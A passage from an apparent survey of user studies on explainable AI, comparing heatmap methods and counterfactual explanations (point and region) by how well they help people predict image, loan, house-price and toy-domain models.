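| Gradient times pixel value | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | **83.4** | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | **74.0** | **85.0** | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | **74.9** | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | **82.5** | 82.6 | 53.7 |

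Grad-CAM raised accuracy by about 21 points on the husky and wolf task, the largest gain from any heatmap in these experiments. This task suits heatmaps best because the surprising fact about the model is which part of the image it uses. Once people see that the heatmap highlights the snow rather than the animal, they know most of what they need. On the fox task, no method helped significantly, and Grad-CAM had the lowest average of all.

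Colin and colleagues suspected that the fox heatmaps failed because they didn't show what mattered within the highlighted regions. For each task, they computed how visually similar the highlighted regions were between the two classes. The more similar the regions were, the less the heatmaps helped, and the fox regions were very similar. If the heatmaps highlight the ears of both species, the viewer still has to work out which property of the ears matters. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three tasks, which also differed in their networks and in how well people could predict those networks without help.

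### When the heatmap gives away the answer

If ordinary heatmaps carry too little information, one that practically contains the answer should help. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* with 42 people who had some machine learning experience. Besides SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, they used an artificial "oracle" map, which they drew using simple rules to point to the right answer.

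In the model selection task, participants saw 32 examples of two networks detecting buses and trains. One network had mistakenly been trained on images of cars, vans and trucks. Participants chose which network was more likely to be right about each of 12 new images. In the counterfactual simulation task, they predicted whether blurring a large rectangle in an image would change a network's output. Some groups saw heatmaps only on the examples, and others also saw them on the questions.

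| Condition | Model selection (%) | Counterfactual simulation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 67.8 ± 9.7 | 56.9 ± 11.5 |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0 ± 9.1 | 65.3 ± 12.3 |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6 ± 8.9 | 63.1 ± 10.4 |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2 ± 9.3 | 54.2 ± 11.6 |
| SmoothGrad, examples and questions | 48.9 ± 10.4 | 63.3 ± 11.2 |
| Grad-CAM, examples and questions | 66.7 ± 9.8 | 58.3 ± 11.5 |
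| Oracle, examples and questions | 75.6 ± 8.9 | 68.1 ± 10.8 |

None of the differences from the group without heatmaps was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With about six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of ten points. Still, in the model selection task, people with the oracle heatmap got about a quarter of the questions wrong, even though the correct answer always followed from the highlighting. Nobody had told them the rules behind the map, and they interpreted it in very different ways. One participant concluded that a network was looking for "long horizontal smears".

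According to the paper's abstract, explanations helped people describe the models more accurately, but the counts support this only for the oracle map in model selection. In that task, 5 of 12 people with the oracle map mentioned that one network mistook cars for buses and trains, compared with 1 of 6 without a heatmap and 3 of 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM.

In counterfactual simulation, people with heatmaps described the network's behavior less well than people without them. When the network had detected no bus or train in the original image, blurring did not change its output. Five of the six people without heatmaps noticed this, compared with 3 of the 24 who had SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM and 4 of the 12 who had the oracle map. Im and colleagues suggest that people who had a heatmap for every image concentrated on reading each one and missed patterns across images.

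### Spotting a model that relies on the wrong thing

Researchers often promote heatmaps as a way to catch spurious signals, which are features that correlate with the label in the training data but have no real connection to it. If every bird appears against the sky, for example, a network may learn to detect sky instead of birds. The husky and wolf result suggests that heatmaps can reveal this kind of flaw, at least to people trying to predict the model's output.

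Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network on pictures of birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo. When shown only sky or bamboo, the network chose the animal paired with that background 97 percent of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds. The heatmaps highlighted them.

They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. For a normal model, the median ratings were 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For a model that relied on the background, the medians were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps highlighted unexpected regions, but some recommended the model anyway.

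Participants were more decisive about a model trained on wrong labels, which received median ratings of 1, 2 and 1. But they overwhelmingly based this judgement on the model's predictions, not the heatmaps. People who know dog breeds can see that a label is wrong, so they may have had little need for the heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would do the same on an unfamiliar task.

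A later experiment added a control group that saw only the predictions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Some of them knew that the model might rely on spurious signals. These are the median recommendations:

| Warned about spurious signals | Model | SmoothGrad | Predictions only |
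|---|---|---|---|
| No | Normal | 4 | 4 |
| No | Spurious | 3 | 4 |
| Yes | Normal | 4 | 3 |
| Yes | Spurious | 3 | 4 |

The heatmaps seem to have shifted ratings in the right direction, since both groups' median was one step lower for the flawed model than for the normal one. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so a tester who gave a 3 hadn't rejected the model. These ratings also measure a decision about the model, so someone could have understood that it relied on a tag in the image and still thought it good enough to use.

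The heatmaps themselves had three weaknesses. In one part of the study, the researchers trained a network to use a hospital tag by adding it to X-rays of one age group. The heatmaps highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but did not reliably reveal the problem on images without it, which may be the only ones an unsuspecting engineer inspects. They often highlighted the tag even for a normal network that ignored it. They also did not reliably reveal a spurious signal that was a blurred background instead of a visible tag.

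Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some heatmap methods produce maps that depend on neither the model nor its training data. They compare such maps to edge detection, which finds the outlines in a photograph without a trained model. An outline of a dog looks like a sensible explanation for the prediction "dog", so a viewer has little reason to doubt it.

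Heatmaps can fail even when the question is only about location. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used heatmaps to judge whether a network relied more on the picture or on a caption printed in it. They were right 52 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 experiments on image heatmaps. The heatmaps helped people in some experiments, but in many others they had no effect or did harm. They helped more often when people had to judge the AI than when they had to judge the image. When people judged the AI, heatmaps usually helped only if its prediction was wrong. The choice of heatmap method made little difference.

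### Setting the correctness by hand

A heatmap can fail to help because it is wrong about the model or because the viewer can't use a correct map. These cases are hard to tell apart with real networks because nobody knows exactly what the correct map would be. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing both the data and the AI's decisions.

Each of their curves had 200 time points and varied randomly. In one stretch of 30 points, they added either a peak, which made the curve class A, or a valley, which made it class B. The random variation produced peaks and valleys of similar size elsewhere, so a person could not easily find the decisive stretch without help. A heatmap marked the stretch, but the stretch's position had nothing to do with the class. To predict the AI's decision, participants had to look at the curve under the highlighting and discover that peaks meant A and valleys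 meant B.

The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without. The heatmap stayed visible throughout. Each person saw only one level of correctness, defined as the share of the highlighted stretch that overlapped with the true one.

| Correctness | Participants | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
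| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Accuracy was 14.6 points lower when highlighting was 70 percent correct than when it was fully correct (95 percent confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2), and 16.5 points lower when it was 55 percent correct (9.0 to 24.0). Accuracy fell by a significant 8.1 points between 85 and 70 percent correctness, but the comparison between 100 and 85 percent was inconclusive. It barely fell further when correctness dropped from 70 to 55 percent, probably because most people were already close to guessing.

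With fully correct highlighting, 23 people, just under half of their group, predicted at least 80 percent of the AI's decisions, while many of the others stayed near chance. When the highlighting was 70 or 55 percent correct, nobody predicted more than 75 percent. Worse heatmaps therefore lowered the averages by reducing the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than by making everyone slightly less accurate.

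It is unclear why so many people failed with a perfect heatmap and a rule as simple as "peak or valley". One possible reason is that the random movements sometimes masked the added peak or valley, so even someone who knew the rule might not have scored 100 percent. The format may also have contributed. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across all groups described only the highlighting and said nothing about the curve beneath it, apparently not realizing that the highlighting showed them which part of the curve to look at.

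### What a correctness score can predict

Developers use computed scores to rank heatmap methods. One way to score a heatmap is to delete the highlighted pixels and check how the prediction changes. *xAI-CV* (2025) describes another, the pointing game, which checks whether the brightest pixel lies on the object. The pointing game would penalise a correct heatmap for the husky and wolf model, because the brightest pixels should be on the snow.

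Colin and colleagues found a weak and possibly negative relationship between a method's deletion score and how much it helped people. Some of the methods with the best scores were among the least useful. According to Baer and colleagues, a 2026 study by Kares and colleagues likewise found that which of three heatmap methods was best depended on whether they were judged by computed scores, ratings or tests of understanding.

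Correctness can still matter. Real heatmap methods also differ in clutter and readability, and their correctness scores may be too close together to affect people. When Baer and colleagues changed only the position of the highlighting, large differences in correctness clearly mattered. Their results suggest that improving correctness from 55 to 70 percent would help users little, and that improving it from 70 to 85 percent would help more. Even with a perfect score, many people would be unable to predict the model.

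Nobody knows where existing methods fall on this scale. A deletion score of 0.85 is not equivalent to an 85 percent overlap, and different computed measures can give conflicting results for the same heatmap. I would therefore trust a correctness score to rule out a very bad method, but not to choose between two decent ones.

Some user studies of heatmaps still rely on ratings. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether heatmaps from three versions of a model gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they inspired trust. The students did not have to predict any outputs. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, similar ratings had modest correlations with accuracy, between 0.28 and 0.43, when the highlighting was fully correct. At lower levels of correctness, the correlations were mostly close to zero.

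Baer and colleagues point out several limits of their experiment. They tested one type of data and one simple rule, with simulated heatmaps whose only systematic error was a shift to one side. Real heatmaps may be wrong in other ways, such as highlighting several unrelated regions. The simulated AI also never made a mistake, so the experiment could not test whether people notice when a correct heatmap reveals bad reasoning.

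Every group also saw some highlighting, so it is unclear whether the misplaced heatmaps misled people or just failed to help them. The experiment by Colin and colleagues provides limited evidence, because it compared heatmaps unrelated to the model with no heatmap. Average accuracy with the unrelated heatmaps was 3.0 points lower for huskies and wolves and 3.8 points lower for foxes, but 1.5 points higher for leaves.

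## Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation tells a refused loan applicant what would change the decision: if she owed 32,500 instead of 40,000, the lender would approve her. With feature importance scores, she would have to work this out herself. Psychologists have found that people imagine such alternatives without prompting, especially after something has gone wrong, so many researchers expected counterfactuals to be easy to understand. But few tested this with users. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review in which only 21 percent of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation included any user tests.

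### Searching for the smallest change

Let x be the original input and y′ the output the person wants. The ideal counterfactual is the x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to M(x′) = y′

where d is some measure of the distance between two inputs. This condition is hard to impose exactly on a complicated model. The best-known method, which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017, replaces it with a penalty:

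x* = argmin over x′ of [ loss(M(x′), y′) + λ · d(x, x′) ]

The loss is small when the model's output is close to the target. The number λ sets the trade-off between the two terms. If λ is too large, the search stays so close to x that the output never changes.

The counterfactual depends heavily on the choice of d. With straight-line distance, the nearest approved version of the refused applicant earns 43,100, owes 35,100 and has 2.18 years in the job. All three features change a little, which is hard to explain and to act on. If d is instead the sum of the absolute changes, the smallest change that gets approval alters only the feature with the largest weight, and the applicant only has to reduce her debt to 32,500. Developers who want few features to change often use this second kind of distance or limit how many features can change.

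Which change counts as smallest also depends on the units. With money measured in tens of thousands, the required change is 0.75 for debt, 1.2 for income and 2 for years in the job, so the change in debt is smallest. With money measured in thousands, the changes in debt and income become 7.5 and 12, and the smallest change is to stay in the job for another two years. Rescaling every feature to the same range removes this dependence on units, but any scale still implies a judgement about how much debt is equivalent to a year of work.

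Developers also usually require a plausible result, because nothing in the formula prevents the search from changing someone's age or giving a house a future construction year. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, generated counterfactuals for house prices and held the postcode fixed, required at least one bathroom and 30 square metres of living space, and ruled out construction years after 2024. Fernández-Loría gives the example of a system that warns a man about his risk of a heart attack. The system might not have warned him if he were a woman, but he can't act on that. Setting an infinite cost on changing his sex directs the search to changes in his habits instead.

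### One point on the decision boundary

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the model's output switches. For the loan model, it consists of all applicants with a score of exactly 0. The refused applicant can reach it by changing any one of the three features:

| Feature | Now | Needed | Change | 0.6 divided by the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt (tens of thousands) | 4 | 3.25 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
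| Income (tens of thousands) | 4 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Years in job | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.3 |

If the lender gives her only the first counterfactual, she knows a single point on the boundary. A different lender that approves everyone who owes 32,500 or less, whatever their income, would give her the same explanation but decide differently about many other people. Someone who earns 80,000, owes 40,000 and has two years in the job scores 4.0 − 3.2 + 0.6 = 1.4 on the loan model, which approves them, but the other lender refuses them. Anyone who mistook the counterfactual for the full rule would wrongly expect the loan model to refuse them too.

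Together, the three counterfactuals reveal how the sizes of the formula's weights compare, since a smaller required change means a larger weight. Dividing 0.6, the distance from her score to the threshold, by each change gives the weights, apart from the minus sign on debt. She probably doesn't know the 0.6, but she can still find the relative weights because the reciprocals of the changes have the same ratios, 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.3.

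This works only because the model is linear, so its boundary is a flat plane that three points are enough to fix. Suppose the lender again subtracts 1.0 from the score of anyone who owes more than 35,000 and has less than three years in the job. The applicant now scores −1.6. Reducing her debt to 32,500 or staying until she has four years in the job still gets her approved, because either change also removes the penalty. Extra income doesn't remove it, so she would need to earn 72,000. The same calculation, scaled so that debt keeps its weight of 0.8, now gives a weight of 0.3 for years and only 0.19 for income. From three correct counterfactuals, she would wrongly conclude that a year in the job counts for more than 10,000 of income, when it counts for less in the formula.

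### Explaining a score and explaining a decision

Fernández-Loría argues that importance weights are the wrong tool for explaining decisions, because a feature can have a large effect on a model's score and no effect on what the system does. One demonstration uses three yes-or-no features, A₁, A₂ and A₃, all of which equal 1. The system acts when this score is at least 1:

score = A₁ + A₂ + 10·A₁·A₃ + 10·A₂·A₃

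A₃ has the largest Shapley value, 10, compared with 6 each for A₁ and A₂, but it can never affect the decision. Setting A₃ to 0 lowers the score from 22 to 2 and leaves the decision unchanged. A₃ adds to the score only when A₁ or A₂ is present, and either of those is enough to reach the threshold of 1 without it.

Computing the Shapley values for the decision itself gives 0.5 for A₁, 0.5 for A₂ and 0 for A₃, which is an improvement. However, a system whose score is A₁·A₂ has the same values, even though people need different advice about the two systems. Someone would have to change both A₁ and A₂ to reverse the first system's decision, but only one of them to reverse the second's. In another example, changing one feature alone reverses the decision, but its weight is 0 because its positive and negative effects cancel in the average.

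The same thing happens with real data. Fernández-Loría trained a model on loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, and simulated a system that refuses applicants whose estimated risk of default is above 23 percent. One refused applicant would have been approved with either an average loan amount or an average income, and each feature had a weight of 0.5. With a threshold 2.5 percentage points lower, the applicant would have needed both changes, but the weights were still 0.5.

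These counterfactuals differ slightly from those in the optimisation above, because each feature can move only to a reference value chosen in advance. If the made-up lender used averages, the refused applicant would have two explanations, her debt and her years in the job. Income would appear in neither, because raising hers to the average wouldn't get her approved, although raising it to 52,000 would. The explanation therefore depends on the reference values, as it did for feature importance. One Lending Club applicant had six counterfactual explanations when the reference was the average applicant, including one that involved only the size of the loan. When the reference was the values expected under the model for similar successful applicants, only one explanation remained, and it involved only income.

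A single counterfactual does not rank the features, which is a good argument for importance weights. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2020) describes a model that outputs 1 when 0.45·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ is at least 0.5. For an input where both features equal 1, lowering either x₁ to 0.88 or x₂ to 0.49 changes the output. Someone who saw only the second change wouldn't learn that x₁ has four and a half times the weight of x₂.

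Features can be ranked by counting how often each one changes across many counterfactuals. Mothilal and Tan did this with Wachter's method and with DiCE, a later method that searches for several counterfactuals at once and favours ones that differ from one another. For 98 percent of the test cases in a German credit dataset with 20 features, the two features that DiCE changed most often were 13th and 18th in LIME's ranking. The two counterfactual methods also gave different rankings, so the result depends on which method generates the counterfactuals.

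Mothilal and Tan distinguish counterfactuals, which identify necessary feature values, from LIME and SHAP, which lean towards sufficient ones. A feature value is necessary for a decision if changing it changes the decision, and sufficient if the decision stays the same however the other features change. On the German data, changing only one of the three top-ranked features produced a counterfactual less than half of the time, while changing the remaining features almost always did. The comparison favours the remaining features, since there are 17 of them to combine, but it shows that people shouldn't assume changing a feature ranked "most important" would change the outcome.

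A counterfactual may suit a refused applicant better than a list of feature weights, but it is less clear which is better for someone who has to predict the model's decisions about other people.

### Predicting a drink-driving app

Warren and colleagues tested this with 127 people and a simulated app that calculated whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used a standard formula with five features: units of alcohol, body weight, duration of drinking, gender, and whether the person's stomach was full or empty. Participants first judged 40 cases, seeing the app's answer after each one, and then judged 40 new cases without feedback.

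The groups differed only in the sentence that came with the app's answer in the first phase. The counterfactual group might read that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. The causal group might read that he was over the limit because he drank four units. The control group read only that he was over the limit. All three groups did forward simulation, because they answered before seeing any explanation of the case.

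| Group | Participants | Accuracy, both phases | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the control group, by 4.6 percentage points (p = 0.003). That is about two more correct answers in 40, on a test where guessing would get 50 percent right. The causal group did not differ significantly from either other group.

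The causal condition names the same feature as the counterfactual but leaves out the alternative case. The 2.2-point difference between these groups is therefore a rough estimate of how much that case helped as an extra observation of the app, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.245). Some of the counterfactuals' benefit may have come from pointing people to a relevant feature.

Participants rated counterfactual explanations as significantly more satisfying than causal ones, and trusted the app more when they received them. The causal group's average ratings were also lower than the control group's, but not significantly. A designer who looked only at the ratings might have concluded that causal explanations were worse than nothing, but the accuracy results don't support that conclusion.

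Warren and colleagues also compared categorical features, such as gender, with continuous ones, such as weight. People were more accurate on questions about categorical features, and they improved between the two phases only on those features. This happened in all three groups, so it wasn't an effect of the explanations. A likely reason is that continuous features have more values to learn. Gender and stomach fullness had two values each in the test material, while weight had 36 and duration had 60, and accuracy in the second phase tended to fall as the number of values rose. The toy loan has the same difficulty, because a counterfactual about debt gives the threshold for one applicant, but the threshold depends on each applicant's income and time in the job.

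Other experiments with counterfactuals have had mixed results. Warren and colleagues describe a 2021 study of a simulated diabetes app by van der Waa and colleagues, in which contrasting rules helped people identify the decisive feature but not predict the app's advice. This is not surprising, since identifying the feature is the easier task. The edits in Hase and Bansal's Decision Boundary condition produced no detectable gain either. Wang and Yin found a benefit for counterfactuals, but their test of understanding combined prediction tasks with questions about which features mattered.

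### Learning to feed aliens

The largest gains come from an experiment in which people chose the inputs themselves. In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), players looked after a pack of small aliens and chose how many leaves to feed them from each of five plants, from zero to six. A decision tree, a model made of nested if-then rules, determined whether the pack grew or shrank. Because the setting was invented, no player had prior knowledge of it.

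Each player made 12 feeding decisions. After every two, they saw a summary of those choices and the results. The counterfactual group also saw, for each choice, a different diet that would have worked better. In the harder version of the game, the pack did better with more leaves of plant 2, up to five, but only if the diet contained one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. The easier version had no condition on plant 5.

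Counterfactuals made a large difference in both versions. In the harder version (39 people analysed), the groups differed significantly from the ninth decision onwards, and by the end every player in the control group was stuck at the minimum pack size of two. In the easier version (43 people), some of the control group improved, but the counterfactual group was ahead from the fifth decision.

Players then named the plants that mattered and the plants that didn't. The table shows the average number of plants they got right:

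| Version | Question | Control | Counterfactual | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | Relevant plants | 1.9 | 3.0 | 0.001 |
| Harder | Irrelevant plants | 2.4 | 3.2 | 0.009 |
| Easier | Relevant plants | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.554 |
| Easier | Irrelevant plants | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.860 |

In the easier version, the counterfactual group had much larger packs but was not detectably better at saying which plants mattered. Kuhl and colleagues suspect that their measure was too coarse, and point out that everyone in the counterfactual group identified plant 2 as relevant, compared with 57 percent of the control group. Alternatively, some players may have copied the suggested diets. Players can grow the pack this way without knowing why it works, so pack size measures understanding less directly than the questions about plants do.

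The control group also had a serious handicap. In the harder version, only about 12 percent of randomly chosen diets meet the conditions on plants 4 and 5. Players without counterfactuals may have seen no good diets in the whole game, while the other group saw up to 12. A third group that saw a few successful diets from other players would have shown whether people needed counterfactuals to their own choices or just examples of success. Without that group, the experiment shows only that counterfactuals help people who would otherwise see few or no good diets.

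Kuhl and colleagues suggest that the game may also have worked because players could try out an idea and see the result immediately. But immediate feedback can't fully explain when counterfactuals help, since participants in the drink-driving experiment also got it and gained much less. Invented or unfamiliar settings don't guarantee a benefit either. In the 2023 journal version, Kuhl and colleagues describe an experiment by Dai and colleagues that used an agricultural task and an abstract one. People who saw counterfactuals performed about as well as people who saw plain descriptions.

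### Higher ratings without better answers

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven kinds of explanation with no explanation in a study of 286 people. Participants read a short story about an imaginary person and answered a multiple-choice question about it, for which a virtual assistant suggested an answer. The suggestion was wrong for five of the 14 main questions. The counterfactual explanations gave the second most likely answer and described how the story would have to change to make that answer the best one.

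Participants rated the explanations on 30 statements, such as "I understood the agent's reasoning", for a total of up to 210 points. Counterfactuals had the highest average, 177, significantly above the 158 for no explanation (p = 0.012). Feature importance averaged 167. Probabilities for each answer had the lowest average, 145, significantly below every other type of explanation. Yet the share of questions people answered correctly did not differ significantly between any conditions.

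Accuracy in this experiment measured decisions made with AI help, since the questions were about the stories. The result therefore isn't evidence that counterfactuals fail to improve understanding. Participants also had no single model whose behavior they could learn, because the researchers wrote all the explanations by hand and told participants that a different assistant was answering each time. The experiment does show that people can rate counterfactuals highly without measurably benefiting from them.

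### Ranges instead of single values

An applicant given the counterfactual "owe 32,500" doesn't know whether the model would also approve a debt of 31,000 or 33,000. Some newer methods therefore give a range for each feature, chosen so that the model approves every combination of values within the ranges. For the refused applicant, one set of ranges is an income of 40,000 to 50,000, a debt of 20,000 to 32,500 and two to four years in the job. The worst combination, with the lowest income, the highest debt and the shortest time in the job, scores exactly 0, which is still enough for approval, so the model approves all the others too.

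The guarantee applies only inside the region, but the model also approves some applicants outside it. For example, someone who earns 60,000, owes 40,000 and has two years in the job is outside the region but scores 0.4 and is approved. The region's edges can also mislead, because an applicant at an edge may be well above the approval threshold. An applicant who earns 40,000, owes 20,000 and has two years in the job is at the bottom of the income range but scores 1.0.

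In 2024, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, compared regions with single points in an experiment on loan decisions with 252 people. They presented each type as a table, as sentences or as marks on number lines, which made six groups. For each refused application, participants saw the explanation and answered one of three kinds of question:

- which of three changes was most likely to get the application approved
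- whether the model would approve a particular new version of the application
- which feature of an approved version would most easily tip it back into refusal

People shown regions answered an average of 9.24 out of 12 questions correctly, compared with 5.46 for people shown points, and they did better on all three kinds of question. The form of presentation had no significant effect on scores, although people took about six minutes with number lines and about eight with sentences.

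The size of the effect depended heavily on the test's design. Participants could see an explanation of the application while they answered each question about it, and the researchers created the possible answers by adjusting the application to fit that explanation. People with regions could often just check whether each number was within its range, and 59 of the 127 said they did something like this. Of the 125 people with points, 45 said they judged how close the new application was to the point, which is unreliable because a nearby application can be on the wrong side of the boundary. The experiment therefore measured how well people could use an explanation of one case to answer questions about that case. This skill is useful to a real applicant, who can keep the lender's letter while she plans what to do. The results don't show that people with regions learned more about the model in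 general, and because every group got an explanation, they also don't show whether points helped at all.

Several counterfactual points may provide some of the benefit of a region. VanNostrand and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bove and colleagues in which people understood a loan model better with several counterfactuals than with one, as the decision boundary example would suggest. But a counterfactual shows that a change would work without giving a reason, and 69 of VanNostrand and colleagues' own participants were confused about why the model required particular values, especially when the suggested change was to ask for a larger loan.

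### House prices and the claim about model understanding

Röber and colleagues compared region counterfactuals, which they call intervals, with point counterfactuals, feature importance and no explanation. They ran the experiment in early 2025 with 236 people recruited online. The model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and it predicted Dutch house prices from ten features such as living area, garden size and year of construction. The feature importance scores were SHAP values. The counterfactuals showed how a house would have to differ for the model to predict a price 50,000 euros lower, and the intervals covered a tenth of each feature's range. Each person saw only one type of explanation, although the abstract describes a within-subjects design.

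Everyone went through three blocks:

1. For 20 houses, participants saw the features, the AI's prediction and the explanation, and estimated the true price. They then learned the true price.
2. For 20 more houses, they saw only the features. They estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction, and afterwards saw both figures and the explanation.
3. For 30 houses, they chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or do it themselves. In half of these cases, three of the ten features were hidden.

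The table compares errors in the first block with those of the control group. Negative numbers mean smaller errors. The values are in standardised units after a statistical transformation, so they don't translate directly into euros.

| Explanation | Difference from control | p |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | −0.097 | 0.163 |
| Point counterfactual | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Interval counterfactual | −0.164 | below 0.05 |

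In the second block, the groups did not differ significantly in estimating the true price or in predicting the AI's output. In the third, the interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the control group did, but only when all the features were visible.

Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals "significantly enhance model understanding" and are superior to the other explanations, but their results don't support either claim very well. In the first block, people estimated a house's price while looking at the AI's own estimate, so the task measured decisions made with AI help. They could do well by staying close to the AI's figure and ignoring the explanation. This is plausible because, in the third block, people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the AI, and the interval group was the most willing to follow it. The analysis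 of the first block compares people's estimates only with the true price, so it can't separate better understanding from greater reliance on the AI.

In the second block, participants predicted the AI's output, which directly tested their objective understanding, and no group was significantly better at it. Röber and colleagues acknowledge this, describing a "limited transfer of understanding". By the definition of understanding in this field's standard tests, that is the main result, and the improvement in price estimates is a separate finding about decisions.

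These results are weak grounds for claiming that intervals are superior to points. Intervals differed significantly from the control group and points did not, but one p-value was just below the usual threshold and the other just above it. The difference between intervals and points was only 0.041, and none of the explanation types differed significantly from each other.

The second block doesn't prove that the explanations were useless for understanding, either. The control group saw the AI's actual prediction after every house, so it had many chances to learn from examples alone. People also had to keep track of ten features. The experimenters didn't test whether the data could rule out a difference large enough to matter, and they could easily have missed a small benefit from intervals, perhaps similar to the one in the drink-driving experiment.

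## A controlled test on images: counterfactuals and concepts against a grid of examples

In the house price experiment, the control group could learn about the model just by watching its predictions. Sixt and colleagues used this kind of learning as the baseline for their comparison. One group saw a grid of images as the baseline, a second saw counterfactual images, and a third saw concept explanations. All three groups then judged what was relevant to the same neural network's predictions.

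The example images in the grid were the baseline, not a method on trial, and people did well with them.

### Two invented animals

To score people's judgements of which attributes are relevant to a network, experimenters need to know which ones it uses. This is hard to establish with photographs because changing one attribute usually changes others. People also bring their own knowledge to familiar pictures. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) mentions that some participants in the cat and horse experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues started reasoning about riding equipment. Pasting animals onto new backgrounds gives experimenters more control, but a dog in a bamboo forest looks odd enough to make people suspect the background.

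Two4Two is a program that draws two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each has four blocks in a row for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is always in an extended position. The other pair sits further in on a Peeky than on a Stretchy.

A number from 0 to 1 describes the position of the movable legs. Animals below 0.48 are always Peekies and animals above 0.52 are always Stretchies. Between these values, both are equally likely. This overlap is deliberate, because a network that could always tell the animals apart by their legs would probably not learn to use anything else.

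The program also controls the animal's colour (from red to blue), the shape of its blocks (from cubes to spheres), the background colour, and the animal's posture, meaning how it bends and rotates. Sixt and colleagues linked two of these attributes to the class:

- Colour gives the network extra information. When the leg position is ambiguous, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. As the legs become clearer, the colours gradually become evenly mixed.
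- Shape gives it no extra information. Clear Peekies mostly have cubes and clear Stretchies mostly have rounded blocks, but the link disappears when the legs are ambiguous.

Background and posture have no connection to the class.

Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a heatmap couldn't separate them. Leg position is a problem for methods that analyse small patches separately, because it depends on where the legs are relative to the spine.

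### What the network relied on

A network doesn't necessarily use every pattern in its training data, so after training theirs, Sixt and colleagues compared its outputs for pairs of images that differed in only one attribute. They recorded how often the predicted class changed and how far the logit typically moved, whether up or down. They also fitted a straight line to predict the change in the logit from the change in the attribute, and calculated R², the share of the variation in the logit changes that the line accounts for. For debt in the original loan formula, R² would be 1, because each extra 10,000 of debt always lowers the score by 0.8.

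| Attribute changed | Class changed (%) | Median change in logit | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7 | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1 | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9 | 0.58 | 0.307 |
| Bending | 3.6 | 0.61 | 0.000 |
| Rotation around the vertical axis | 3.5 | 0.67 | 0.001 |
| Background colour | 2.6 | 0.52 | 0.006 |

The figure of 41.7 percent for leg position is high compared with the roughly 50 percent expected from a network that used only the legs. If the new leg position is random, it falls on the same side of the middle about half of the time, and such a network would then keep its answer.

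Shape is a borderline case. Changing it altered the class only slightly more often than bending the animal did, and typically moved the logit slightly less. The two differ clearly only in R², because changing the shape tended to move the logit in a predictable direction, while bending moved it in a random one.

The correct answers were that legs, colour and shape are relevant, and that background and posture are irrelevant. An attribute counted as relevant only if it had a systematic effect on the output. Bending an ambiguous animal can change its class, but a participant who called posture relevant for that reason would have been marked wrong.

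R² can also miss a nonlinear effect, because it comes from fitting a straight line. Rotation runs through a full circle, so its effect could rise and then fall over one turn, leaving R² near zero. The network had no obvious reason to learn such an effect, since posture was independent of the class, but the published measures don't rule it out.

### Three ways to show 50 images

Each group saw ten rows of five images. The image grid's columns were sorted by logit, so people could look down a column to see what the images had in common and along a row to see what changed with the network's output. An earlier version by Schuessler and colleagues had 30 rows, which Sixt and colleagues cut to ten because pilot studies showed that people's attention was limited.

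The counterfactual display had the same columns, but each row showed a single animal changing step by step. Sixt and colleagues generated these images with an invertible neural network, whose calculations can run backwards. The network turns an image x into a list of numbers z, called features, and then computes the logit with a linear formula:

z = φ(x)

f(x) = wᵀz + b

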